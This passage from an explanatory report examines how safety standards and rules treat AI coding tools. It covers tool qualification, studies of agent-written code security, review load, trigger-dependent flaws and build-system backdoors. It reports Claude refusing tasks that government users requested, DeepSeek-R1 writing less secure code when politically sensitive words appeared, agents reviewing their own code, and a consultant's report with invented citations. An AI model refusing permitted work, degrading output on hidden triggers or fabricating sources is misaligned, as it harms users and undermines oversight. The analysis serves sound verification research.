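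The court's reasons also fit run-time AI better than AI used only to write code. The judges noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing some tasks government users requested, and that the Department was unsure Claude would perform as needed in a military operation. If Claude refused to write part of a program, the contractor would find out before delivery, and Claude would have no chance to refuse once the program was finished. Code-only use therefore seems more likely than not to fall outside the designation. But the government's concession was about section 3252, and a contractor would be unwise to assume that it also applies to section 4713 without written confirmation from the Department.

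Even with that confirmation, the contractor might not be able to use its subscription. If its contract incorporates Instruction 8430.01, the contractor can't put non-public Department code into a commercial service outside the Department's systems, whichever company runs the service.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision seems to have appeared by early December, so the September ruling stands.

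## How safety standards treat the tools that make a product

The Defense Department's rule that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified input is only a few months old, but aviation has had similar rules since at least 1992. DO-178B, that year's edition of aviation's main software standard, covered the tools developers use to write and check an aircraft's software. These tools do not run on the aircraft, but a faulty one can put an error into software that does, or miss an error already there.

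*Tool qualification* means gathering evidence that a team can trust a tool for a stated use. The main standards for cars and for industrial safety equipment have similar procedures, all of which predate coding agents.

### When a tool needs qualification

The current aviation standards are DO-178C for software and DO-330 for tools. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, accepts them as one way, though not the only way, to show that an aircraft's software meets the agency's regulations.

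A team has to qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). The Forum is a user group of the two bodies that publish the standards, and its papers explain the standards without being official policy. The team can work through three questions:

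1. Does it rely on the tool to meet one of the standard's objectives? If not, the tool needs no qualification.
2. Could the tool introduce an error, or fail to detect one?
3. Does anyone verify the output independently of the tool? If so, the tool needs no qualification.

A compiler could easily introduce a dangerous error, because it produces the program that the aircraft runs. Teams still usually don't qualify compilers, because they test the compiled program thoroughly. Morgan's comparison of AI to a power drill omits that the amount of evidence required for a tool depends on whether anyone checks what it produces.

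### Aviation's three criteria and five levels

If a tool needs qualification, the amount of evidence required depends on how dangerous a failure of the aircraft software would be and on what the tool does. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effects would be minor. It also sorts tools by three criteria, which *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains with examples.

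Criterion 1 covers tools that could insert an error because their output becomes part of the aircraft software. Criterion 3 covers tools that can only miss errors, such as a program that checks whether code follows the team's coding rules. Criterion 2 also covers tools that can only miss errors, but applies when the team uses the result to justify skipping other work. For example, a team might use a program that looks for possible divisions by zero, and then drop some of its tests because the program found none.

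The criterion and the software level together give one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other work | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

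Suppose engineers draw a diagram of how an aircraft's flight controls should respond to the pilot, and a code generator turns the diagram into source code. A failure in that code could bring the aircraft down, so the software is level A. The generator's output goes into the aircraft, so criterion 1 applies. If engineers check all the code against the diagram, the generator needs no qualification. Otherwise it needs TQL-1, which has 76 objectives.

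Most tools are TQL-5, which has only 14 objectives and requires no evidence about the tool's development. TQL-1 requires a lot of this evidence, and Pothon says the effort is comparable to that for the aircraft software itself. The generator's developers have to write down every rule for translating a diagram into code, check that the rules are correct, and test that the generator follows them. The team can then skip much of the code review, although it still has to measure things like the program's worst-case running time. Qualification shows only that the code matches the diagram, so if the diagram is wrong, the code will be wrong too.

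Another paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms that if developers use a second tool to build a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4, and nobody verifies the second tool's output, the second tool needs qualification too. A company that had a coding agent write part of its code generator would therefore have to verify the agent's code or qualify the agent.

### The classes used for industrial equipment and cars

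Ibrahim and Durak explain that each standard has its own names for categories of tools. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown, has three categories. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the program. A T2 tool tests or checks the program and could miss an error. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces something that ends up in the program, directly or indirectly. For T3 tools, the standard requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or, if there is no such evidence, effective measures against the faults the tool might cause.

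ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has three *tool confidence levels* (TCLs), which depend on how the team uses the tool. Suppose a coding agent writes the code that releases an electric parking brake. The team would classify the agent in three steps:

1. **Tool impact.** Could a malfunction of the agent introduce an error or leave one undetected? It could, so the impact is TI2. Otherwise it would be TI1, and the agent would need no qualification.
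2. **Error detection.** How confident is the team that it would prevent or detect such an error? If engineers review every line against the requirements and test the result thoroughly, they can justify high confidence, or TD1. Medium confidence is TD2, and anything lower is TD3.
3. **Confidence level.** TI2 with TD1 gives TCL1, which requires no qualification. With TD2 it gives TCL2, and with TD3 it gives TCL3, the most demanding level.

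The same agent can thus be TCL1 in a company that carefully checks the code it writes and TCL3 in one that barely looks at it. IEC 61508 would put the agent in T3 in both cases, because the class depends on what the tool produces. Checking the code would still count among the measures against faults.

| Use of a coding agent | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | DO-178C, level A software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code, and people verify all of it | T3 | TCL1 | No qualification |
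| Writes code, and nobody verifies it | T3 | TCL3 | TQL-1 |
| Checks code against coding rules, and nobody repeats the check | T2 | Depends on later checks | TQL-5 |

None of these standards applies to a benefits calculator. If one did, it would cover the agent that wrote calculator B, even though B contains no AI. It would also cover any conventional code generator that did the same job.

### Whether a language model could be qualified

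Tool qualification is meant to give confidence "at least equivalent to that of the processes" the tool replaces, according to a passage of DO-178C quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. If a language model writes level A code that nobody checks, it has to be as trustworthy as the reviews and analyses it replaces. There are four main obstacles to showing that it is.

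The most practical difficulty with qualifying AI tools is that models keep changing. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a survey of AI for software that controls machines, notes that each new version of a tool needs requalification, which is slow and expensive. When a conventional tool changes, its developers can work out which parts are affected and retest those. Retraining a model may alter all of its parameters, so its developers may not be able to safely assume that any part is unaffected. A company could avoid this by keeping one version of a model on its own computers for years. It would also have to freeze the agent's standing instructions, its other tools and any documents it looks up, because they all influence the code.

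A more familiar objection is that the same request to a language model can produce different programs. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it usually chooses among them partly at random. DO-178B allowed qualification only for tools that gave the same output for the same input in the same environment. A company that controls the computers can turn off the random choice and, with some care, get repeatable results. But this would help only to a limited extent, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and a slightly different wording of the request may still produce quite different code.

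The lack of a specification is harder to fix. Developers of a conventional code generator can state that an addition symbol in the diagram becomes a plus sign in the code, then test that rule. No one can write a complete list of rules for turning English requests into correct programs. "The code does what the user wanted" is a reasonable goal, but testers may not be able to tell from each request what the user wanted.

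Testing can't make up for this, because testers can't try every possible request or use known rules to predict how the model will handle the rest. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible requests that are 100 pieces long, and even the sensible ones are far too numerous to test. The number of possible diagrams is also unlimited, but a conventional generator handles each symbol by a known rule. Testers who have checked the rules and the ways they combine can be fairly confident about a diagram they have never seen. They have no comparable reason to expect that a model which handled 10,000 requests correctly will handle the next one correctly.

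These difficulties extend beyond coding. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI and safety, lists the lack of a prior specification, limited test coverage and unpredictability among the problems of verifying AI in general. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report in full.

Qualifying a general-purpose language model at TQL-1 therefore seems practically impossible with current methods. TQL-5 is more plausible for a narrow job. If a model only checks whether code follows 50 written rules, the team can specify the job and test the model on code with known violations, without information from the vendor about how the model works. The tests would still have to show that the model catches violations reliably enough for the team to stop looking for them.

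### Leaving the model unqualified and verifying its output

Teams usually don't qualify the model. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* explains that a team doesn't have to qualify a tool if it verifies the tool's output as DO-178C requires, and that it can do this with a mixture of human reviews, analyses and other tools. The model is then roughly in the position of a programmer whose work others must check before it is used in flight.

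For level A software, those checks are extensive. Reviewers confirm that the code matches its detailed requirements and that each part of the code traces back to a requirement. Testers then write tests based on the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. They also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For instance, if the code allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the engine is idling, one pair of tests has to show that changing only the state of the wheels changes the result, and another pair has to show the same for the engine.

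This method is good at catching a typical fault of language models, which is adding something nobody requested. Suppose the model adds a third condition about airspeed. Tests based on the requirements may never exercise it, in which case the coverage measurements will show the gap. The method is much weaker if the requirements are wrong or incomplete, because the code can still match them. *Culture Clashes* (2026) describes engineers extending the use of language models to almost every task in developing safety-critical systems. If a model also drafted the requirements, people would have to verify them as carefully as the code, since DO-178C's tool rules cover both.

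A team can use a qualified tool to check an unqualified model's output, which would reduce the work for human reviewers. But according to Pothon's earlier guide, DO-330's supporting material warns that a single error could affect both tools. It suggests using separate development teams or different technical approaches, and it identifies even shared software libraries as a potential problem. This is a strong reason not to rely on tests written by the same model that wrote the code. If the model misread the requirement about reverse thrust, its test may check for the wrong behavior, and the faulty code will pass.

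Full verification removes much of the saving from using a model. The developers of a conventional code generator do most of the qualification work once, and teams can reuse much of the evidence while they keep the same version. With an unqualified model, the team has to verify new code every time the model writes it, even if an agent rewrites flight software every night.

### Rules that mention AI used in development

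ISO/IEC TR 5469 separates build-time AI from run-time AI more clearly than any of the laws in earlier sections. It defines six *usage levels* for AI in connection with safety systems:

| Usage level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automated decisions |
| A2 | In the safety system, but without making automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions |
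| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that can't |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it |

If the calculators were safety systems, calculator C would be at level A1. Calculator B would probably be at level B1, because it decides cases automatically and AI helped to develop it. Calculator A would have no level.

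The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle class I with existing safety standards, while class II needs additional methods. For class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out in 2024. Deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III, and that probably includes the models behind coding agents.

Moving the AI from the product to the development process does not change the result much. For class III technology, the report gives B1 and B2 the same entry as A1, which is that no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. But it allows developers to treat a learned model as class I in some cases, if people can analyze and verify what it learned. By analogy, a team that fully verifies a program written by AI could rely on existing standards for the program, even if it couldn't verify the AI.

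TR 5469 sets no binding requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will include requirements on using AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the project by the German standards body DIN. The draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a June workshop on Linux in safety-critical products. TS 22440 still seems to be a draft as of early December. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* lists 11 April as the closing date for comments on the third part, which contains examples.

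In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed an approach to AI tools that closely follows the existing rule. Its paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators proposed that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output (EASA, 2026). Under the proposal, an organization that relies on unverified output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper is not a regulation, and EASA's formal work has concentrated on AI that operates in aviation. Its November 2025 proposal for detailed rules covers machine learning, with generative AI to follow later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA also published broader draft guidance in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

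The FAA appears to have no specific rules on AI coding tools, so its 2017 circular and the two DO standards apply to a language model as they would to any other tool. This is consistent with the FAA's roadmap for AI safety, which advises using existing aviation requirements and treating AI "as a tool, not a human".

Medicines regulators have considered rules much closer to a ban. The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) tells companies how to make medicines, and a proposed Annex 22 would add rules on AI. Under the July 2025 draft, companies should not use generative AI or language models in critical GMP applications, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The draft allowed for their use in non-critical ones, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

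An AI system that inspects vials on a production line is build-time AI for the medicine, which contains no software, and run-time AI for the inspection equipment. Annex 22 is therefore a precedent for regulating AI that is absent from the finished product, but it is less clear that Annex 22 would cover a model that only wrote the equipment's code. Regulating production this closely makes sense for medicines because many tests destroy the tablet or vial. A company can't test everything it sells, so it has to rely partly on how it made the rest. Software is different because testing a program leaves it intact and every copy is the same.

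The final text may not keep the restriction. After companies and others supported allowing these technologies, the European Medicines Agency began to reassess it and held a workshop on possible safeguards on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Under its work plan, the agency aims to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, according to Scilife, which sells quality-management software. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), updated on 19 October, still describes only the consultation draft.

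### Compilers are predictable and language models are not

Critics of these comparisons can object that safety engineers developed tool qualification for predictable tools. A compiler follows fixed rules, and thousands of users may have found its faults already. A language model doesn't reliably follow fixed rules, and even if it has many users, they can't be relied on to have found its faults. One possible conclusion is that the precedent fails because a model is more like a programmer, and standards don't qualify programmers as tools. The opposite conclusion is that the precedent applies more strongly, because it would be odd to examine a predictable code generator closely and let an unpredictable one through.

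The second conclusion is more convincing, since the need for qualification never depended on predictability. A conventional code generator is highly predictable but still needs TQL-1 if nobody checks its level A code. A compiler can go unqualified because the team tests what it produces. By the same rule, a team that can't gather the evidence to qualify a language model has to verify all of its output. Comparing the model to a programmer supports the same requirement, because DO-178C requires teams to verify code written by people as well.

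Unpredictability does make past success weaker evidence. DO-330 lets a team cite a tool's service record to support its qualification, and a compiler that has worked on many similar programs deserves some trust on the next one. A model's record on other requests is weaker support, particularly if the vendor has updated the model since. Checks designed for compilers' and programmers' errors may also be less effective at catching a model's errors, and settling that question requires evidence about AI-written code.

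The precedent gives only limited support to wider AI rules, because it applies to software that can hurt people and requires less effort when the possible harm is smaller. DO-178C has no objectives for software that doesn't affect safety, whether a person or a program wrote it. To apply the same approach to calculator B, an agency would first have to decide how serious a wrongful refusal of benefits is. It could then set the amount of checking to match, without having to define AI.

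## Whether checking the finished software is enough

Under DO-178C, a team may use an unqualified tool to write flight software if it verifies everything the tool produces. Product rules depend on the same idea, that people can judge a program by examining it, without knowing who or what wrote it. How well this works depends on what they are checking for. An inspector can compare every income limit in calculator B with the policy manual, but a security check can cover only a sample of the possible attacks on B. Ordinary tests will probably miss a fault that affects one application in a million.

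### Proofs that a computer can check

Authorship matters least for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In November 2026, Physical Superintelligence announced that its AI research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

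The conjecture is about polynomials, which PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares to a dial wired to on-off switches. The dial's reading is always between 0 and 1, and each group of up to d switches adds or subtracts a fixed amount when all its switches are on. Let v be the variance of the reading across all the settings. According to the conjecture, there is a switch that, when flipped, changes the reading by at least a fixed power of v/d on average, however many switches there are.

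PSI's system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. Lean is a computer language for mathematics with a built-in checker that confirms each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. One invalid step makes the proof fail. The check uses only the text of the proof, so the result is the same whether the author was a famous mathematician, a language model or someone trying to cheat. The check also covers every polynomial, so nobody has to choose which ones to test.

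Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, accepted an AI proof of the conjecture he had posed with Andris Ambainis. He did so before he had understood the proof, because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone over it and understood it. Experts can't always go over a proof this way. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that another AI proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about 200 days to read at one line a second without a break.

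Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one people had in mind. A switch's *influence* is the change in the reading when someone flips it, squared and averaged over all settings. A standard inequality shows that v is at most a quarter of the sum of the influences, so if there are n switches, at least one has an influence of 4v/n or more. This proves a version of the conjecture in which the guaranteed change shrinks as the number of switches grows. That version is easy to prove and almost useless for quantum computing, where the data can be enormously long. If someone had entered this weaker version in Lean by mistake, Lean would have accepted the proof.

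Someone who understands the problem therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. They should also confirm that the author didn't add a convenient axiom. The checker could also have a bug, but using a second, independently written checker makes it much less likely that a false proof will be accepted.

Programmers can prove things about software in the same way. They could prove that, for any income and household size, B refuses a household whose income is above the limit. But a person would still have to translate the policy manual into formal rules or check a model's translation. If the limit in the formal rules is wrong, the proof will show only that B always applies that wrong limit. The proof also doesn't cover anything the rules leave out, such as whether B writes applicants' incomes to a log file that anyone in the office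 can open.

Some checks can be complete without a proof. If B's table has only ten income limits, a clerk can compare them all with the manual. A computer can sometimes try every input, too. Ten household sizes, 10,000 whole-dollar incomes and 20 yes-or-no questions give about 105 billion combinations. A computer that tests a million a second would finish in 29 hours, but with ten more questions it would need more than three years. The agency would also need correct answers to compare with B's. It could get them by having people write calculator A independently, but both calculators might contain the same misreading of the manual.

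### How often agent-written code is secure

Security is harder to check because attackers keep inventing new methods. Even if a program withstands the attacks testers try, another might still work. Testers with limited time therefore want to know how many flaws to expect, and studies of AI-written code can help them estimate that.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six leading agents on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code that contained each one and asked the agents to rewrite the missing code. They made three tasks from each vulnerability: filling in part of a file, writing whole files and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether attacks on it succeeded.

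In one task, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had to write a service that imports archives of YAML files, a common format for settings. It made 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. The code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked but failed all four security tests, because the model had chosen a YAML loader that lets an uploaded file create objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe loader and passed both sets of tests.

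An older benchmark, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, asked agents to add features that human programmers had once implemented insecurely. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 48 tasks and ran it five times on each. The results were very different:

| Study | Tasks | Agents | Code that worked | Code that worked and was secure |
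|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 186 | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | 450 | Six agents from 2026 | 73.6% to 91.3% | 16.4% to 25.1% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | 48 | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap between 25% and 87%. Wu and colleagues picked their public vulnerabilities partly for difficulty, favoring large projects and flaws whose fixes touched many files and lines, so 25% is not an estimate of how much ordinary agent-written code is secure.

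The low scores also don't show that agents write less secure code than people do. For both of the harder benchmarks, the researchers started from code known to be vulnerable and kept only security tests that this code failed, so the original code would score zero.

The instructions given to an agent also affect how secure its code is. Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other agents gained 15 to 17 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained about one. A buyer can't tell from the finished program whether the developer included that sentence, but can still run the security tests.

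The agents did best at preventing flaws that are visible in the code itself. About 34% of their attempts at memory-safety tasks, such as not writing past the end of a block of memory, produced code that worked and was secure. Only 0.7% of attempts did so on tasks where the code might reveal information it should withhold. Preventing such leaks usually depends on a policy that nobody had put in the instructions. In B's case, a tester would have to know whether a caseworker in one county may see applicants from another, even if people had written the code.

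### Comparisons with code written by people

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 human-written functions from public projects, had three AI models write their own versions from each function's description, and ran automated scanners on all the versions. In Python, the scanners found at least one security problem in 5.6% of the human functions and 8.0% of those from OpenAI's model. The gap was wider in Java, at 3.0% and 8.2%. In C, however, the human code had more of the most serious findings than the code from OpenAI's model, with 13,565 compared to 5,941.

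Most of the models were fairly old, and they wrote single functions without seeing the rest of the project. Their functions were about half as long as the human ones, so the scanners had less code to find problems in. Improta and colleagues tested the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks chosen because they tended to produce problems, and the scanners flagged security issues in about a third of its answers.

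Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched 8,933 pull requests that agents and people made to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The rate varied a lot between agents. Claude Code's was 9.5%, possibly because its typical change was over nine times as long as a person's. Project owners later undid 6.1% of merged changes from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from Cognition's Devin.

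Kraishan's result is closer to real use because the code had to fit into a working project, but people may have given the agents easier tasks. His search also finds only flaws that match a simple pattern. The two studies give little support to a rule that treats AI-written code as less secure in general. The agent, the programming language and the task seem to matter at least as much as whether a human wrote the code.

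Knowing whether a person or a model wrote the code can still help a tester decide where to look. In Improta and colleagues' Python sample, the scanners flagged possible command injection 13,419 times in code from OpenAI's model and 2,243 times in human code. Command injection lets an attacker make the program run an operating-system command. In C, the scanners flagged more possible buffer overflows in the human code. A tester with a day to check a Python program might reasonably start with command injection if a model had written it.

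The code around the new program is another clue. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects that were identical except for whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. The effect was only 3.4% when agents wrote a new web application next to insecure ones. The larger figure is uncertain because it comes from only 20 pairs of tasks, but it suggests that a tester who finds one flaw in an agent-maintained program should look for copies of it.

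### Whether reviewers can keep up

A rule that relies on checking finished software works only if someone has time to check it. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that over one year at Meta, significant lines per change rose by 106% and changes per developer rose by 51%. If both averages cover the same changes, each developer was submitting about three times as much code. Reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours.

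For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) interviewed 24 people at a large software company and analyzed 2,590 survey responses. AI-assisted coding made reviewers' work harder because changes were larger and more numerous, and developers took less responsibility for them. Reviewers who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up.

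*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing that review is under strain.

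Public projects show a similar pattern. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among reviewed pull requests within the same projects, people reviewed 8% of agents' pull requests without any AI reviewer, compared with 25% of people's. People may also need longer to review AI code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review.

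Rejection rates for AI-generated code vary widely. Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernization at a US Navy research center, said his teams reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which examined changes meant to make programs faster, found that someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. In Kraishan's data, 83% of Codex's pull requests had been merged, compared with 76% of people's and 43% of those from GitHub's Copilot agent. Codex's users may have discarded its worst attempts before opening a pull request, which would raise its merge rate.

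These figures don't show how many faults got past the reviewers. A 70% rejection rate could mean that the Navy's reviewers are careful, that the model's drafts are poor, or both. It does show that reviewers are checking the drafts. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, told GovCIO Media that a team that accepts everything will end up with "some ugly code".

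AI can do part of the reviewing. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. That is useful for a check that takes little effort, but it misses about three flaws in ten. A different model might catch some of the rest, because models make different mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the best of six agents wrote working and secure code for 113 tasks, while at least one of the six did so for 198. To choose a different model as reviewer, the team has to know which one wrote the code, and it could look that up in a provenance record.

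### How many tests it takes to find a rare fault

If a program fails on a proportion p of cases in use, and a tester runs n cases chosen at random from the same mix, the probability that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with n passes can be taken as the value of p that makes this probability 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so −np ≈ −3 and p ≈ 3/n.

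By the *rule of three*, 300 tests without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If the true rate is one in a million, a tester who runs a million tests still has a 37% chance of missing the fault.

The formula does not depend on who wrote the program, so the rule applies equally to A and B. But the rule assumes that the program stays the same. If an agent rewrites B every night, yesterday's three million tests may be weak evidence about today's version, and the agency has to start again or show that the change could not have affected the results. The tests also have to resemble real use, and someone has to be able to recognize a wrong answer.

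An accidental error in one of every million benefits calculations may be tolerable if the affected household can appeal. The same error rate is much less reassuring when someone can trigger the fault on purpose. Suppose a hidden instruction gives full access to anyone who enters a particular 64-bit number. A computer trying a million numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all, but the person who planted the instruction needs only one attempt. Random testing would almost certainly miss the instruction. Reading the code is far more promising, because a line that compares the input with an unexplained number should look odd to a careful reviewer.

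### Words that changed the security of DeepSeek's code

Unusual conditions can also affect the model while it is writing. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reports experiments on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January. The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied a description of the customer that had no bearing on the code. They used 121 versions of the description and ran each combination five times, producing 30,250 responses.

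When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of the responses contained vulnerable code, compared with 19% without any such description. CrowdStrike reports that mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, which are also politically sensitive in China, made the code significantly less secure too.

In a separate test, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page but no code to check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Requests for a football fan club's site also produced flaws, but much less severe ones.

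The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description had only 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the baseline also had 250 responses, chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly 3% of comparisons, and the researchers tried 120 other descriptions. Several related subjects had the same effect, which is more persuasive.

Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 responses. Random errors by the judge would tend to hide a real difference, but the judge could have created a false one if the same political words influenced it. A replication that tested the code with actual attacks instead of an AI judge would resolve much of this doubt. It would also need to test newer models, since the one in this study is now nearly two years old.

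CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions might have given some words negative associations, which affected its coding.

If the finding is right, it matters more for judging a model than for judging a program. The missing login check was in the website's code, where a reviewer could find it without knowing anything about the request. But a company might test a model on neutral tasks, find few flaws and then check the model's later programs less carefully. A customer in Tibet could then receive worse code than the company expected from those tests.

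### When the source code is clean but the program is not

Reading the source code is usually the best way to find a hidden instruction, but it works only if the source matches the program that people run. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could break that connection:

1. Someone changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. The password program's own source stays clean.
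2. They add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. They compile this altered source once, which gives them an altered compiler.
4. They delete both changes from the source and leave the altered compiler in use.

From then on, the source code of both the password program and the compiler contains no trace of the change. But anyone who uses the altered compiler to compile the clean compiler source gets another altered compiler, which will again add the secret password to the password program. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code of this kind.

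David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, later developed another way to catch it, called *diverse double-compiling*. The tester compiles the clean compiler source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with and the process is repeatable, the final program should match it bit for bit. Any difference needs investigating. The method fails only if the second compiler contains a matching trick, which is unlikely if different people made that compiler.

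A similar attack succeeded in 2020 against SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software helps organizations monitor their networks. The attackers put a malicious program on the system that built Orion. When a build started, the program replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, then restored the original afterward. SolarWinds' developers could have read every line of their stored source code without finding the backdoor. The company signed the resulting updates as genuine, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them.

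Testing the finished updates might not have helped either. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and stopped if it detected common security-analysis tools, so a short laboratory test could easily have missed it. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020, more than eight months after the first affected release, while investigating a breach of its own network.

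Neither case involved AI, and a model that only writes source code can't hide anything in this way, because a reviewer can read all of its work. The risk is greater if an agent can also change the build scripts or choose the compiler, since it could then alter the program after the review. An agency can guard against this by having two separate systems build B from the reviewed source and comparing the results bit for bit. The comparison would reveal tampering on either system, whether by a person or an agent.

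## Documents and designs produced with AI

A consultant's report, a legal argument and a drawing of a bridge can't be checked by running tests, so people who rely on one have to read it closely or trust someone who did. From the start, rules about AI in these documents have therefore had to address AI used to produce them. An institution can regulate the tool, require the author to disclose its use, hold a named person responsible, or judge only the finished work. Institutions usually choose based on practices that predate AI.

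### A consultant's report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and policy, much as a tester would compare calculator A with the benefits manual. Its July 2025 report cited academic papers that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025). CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

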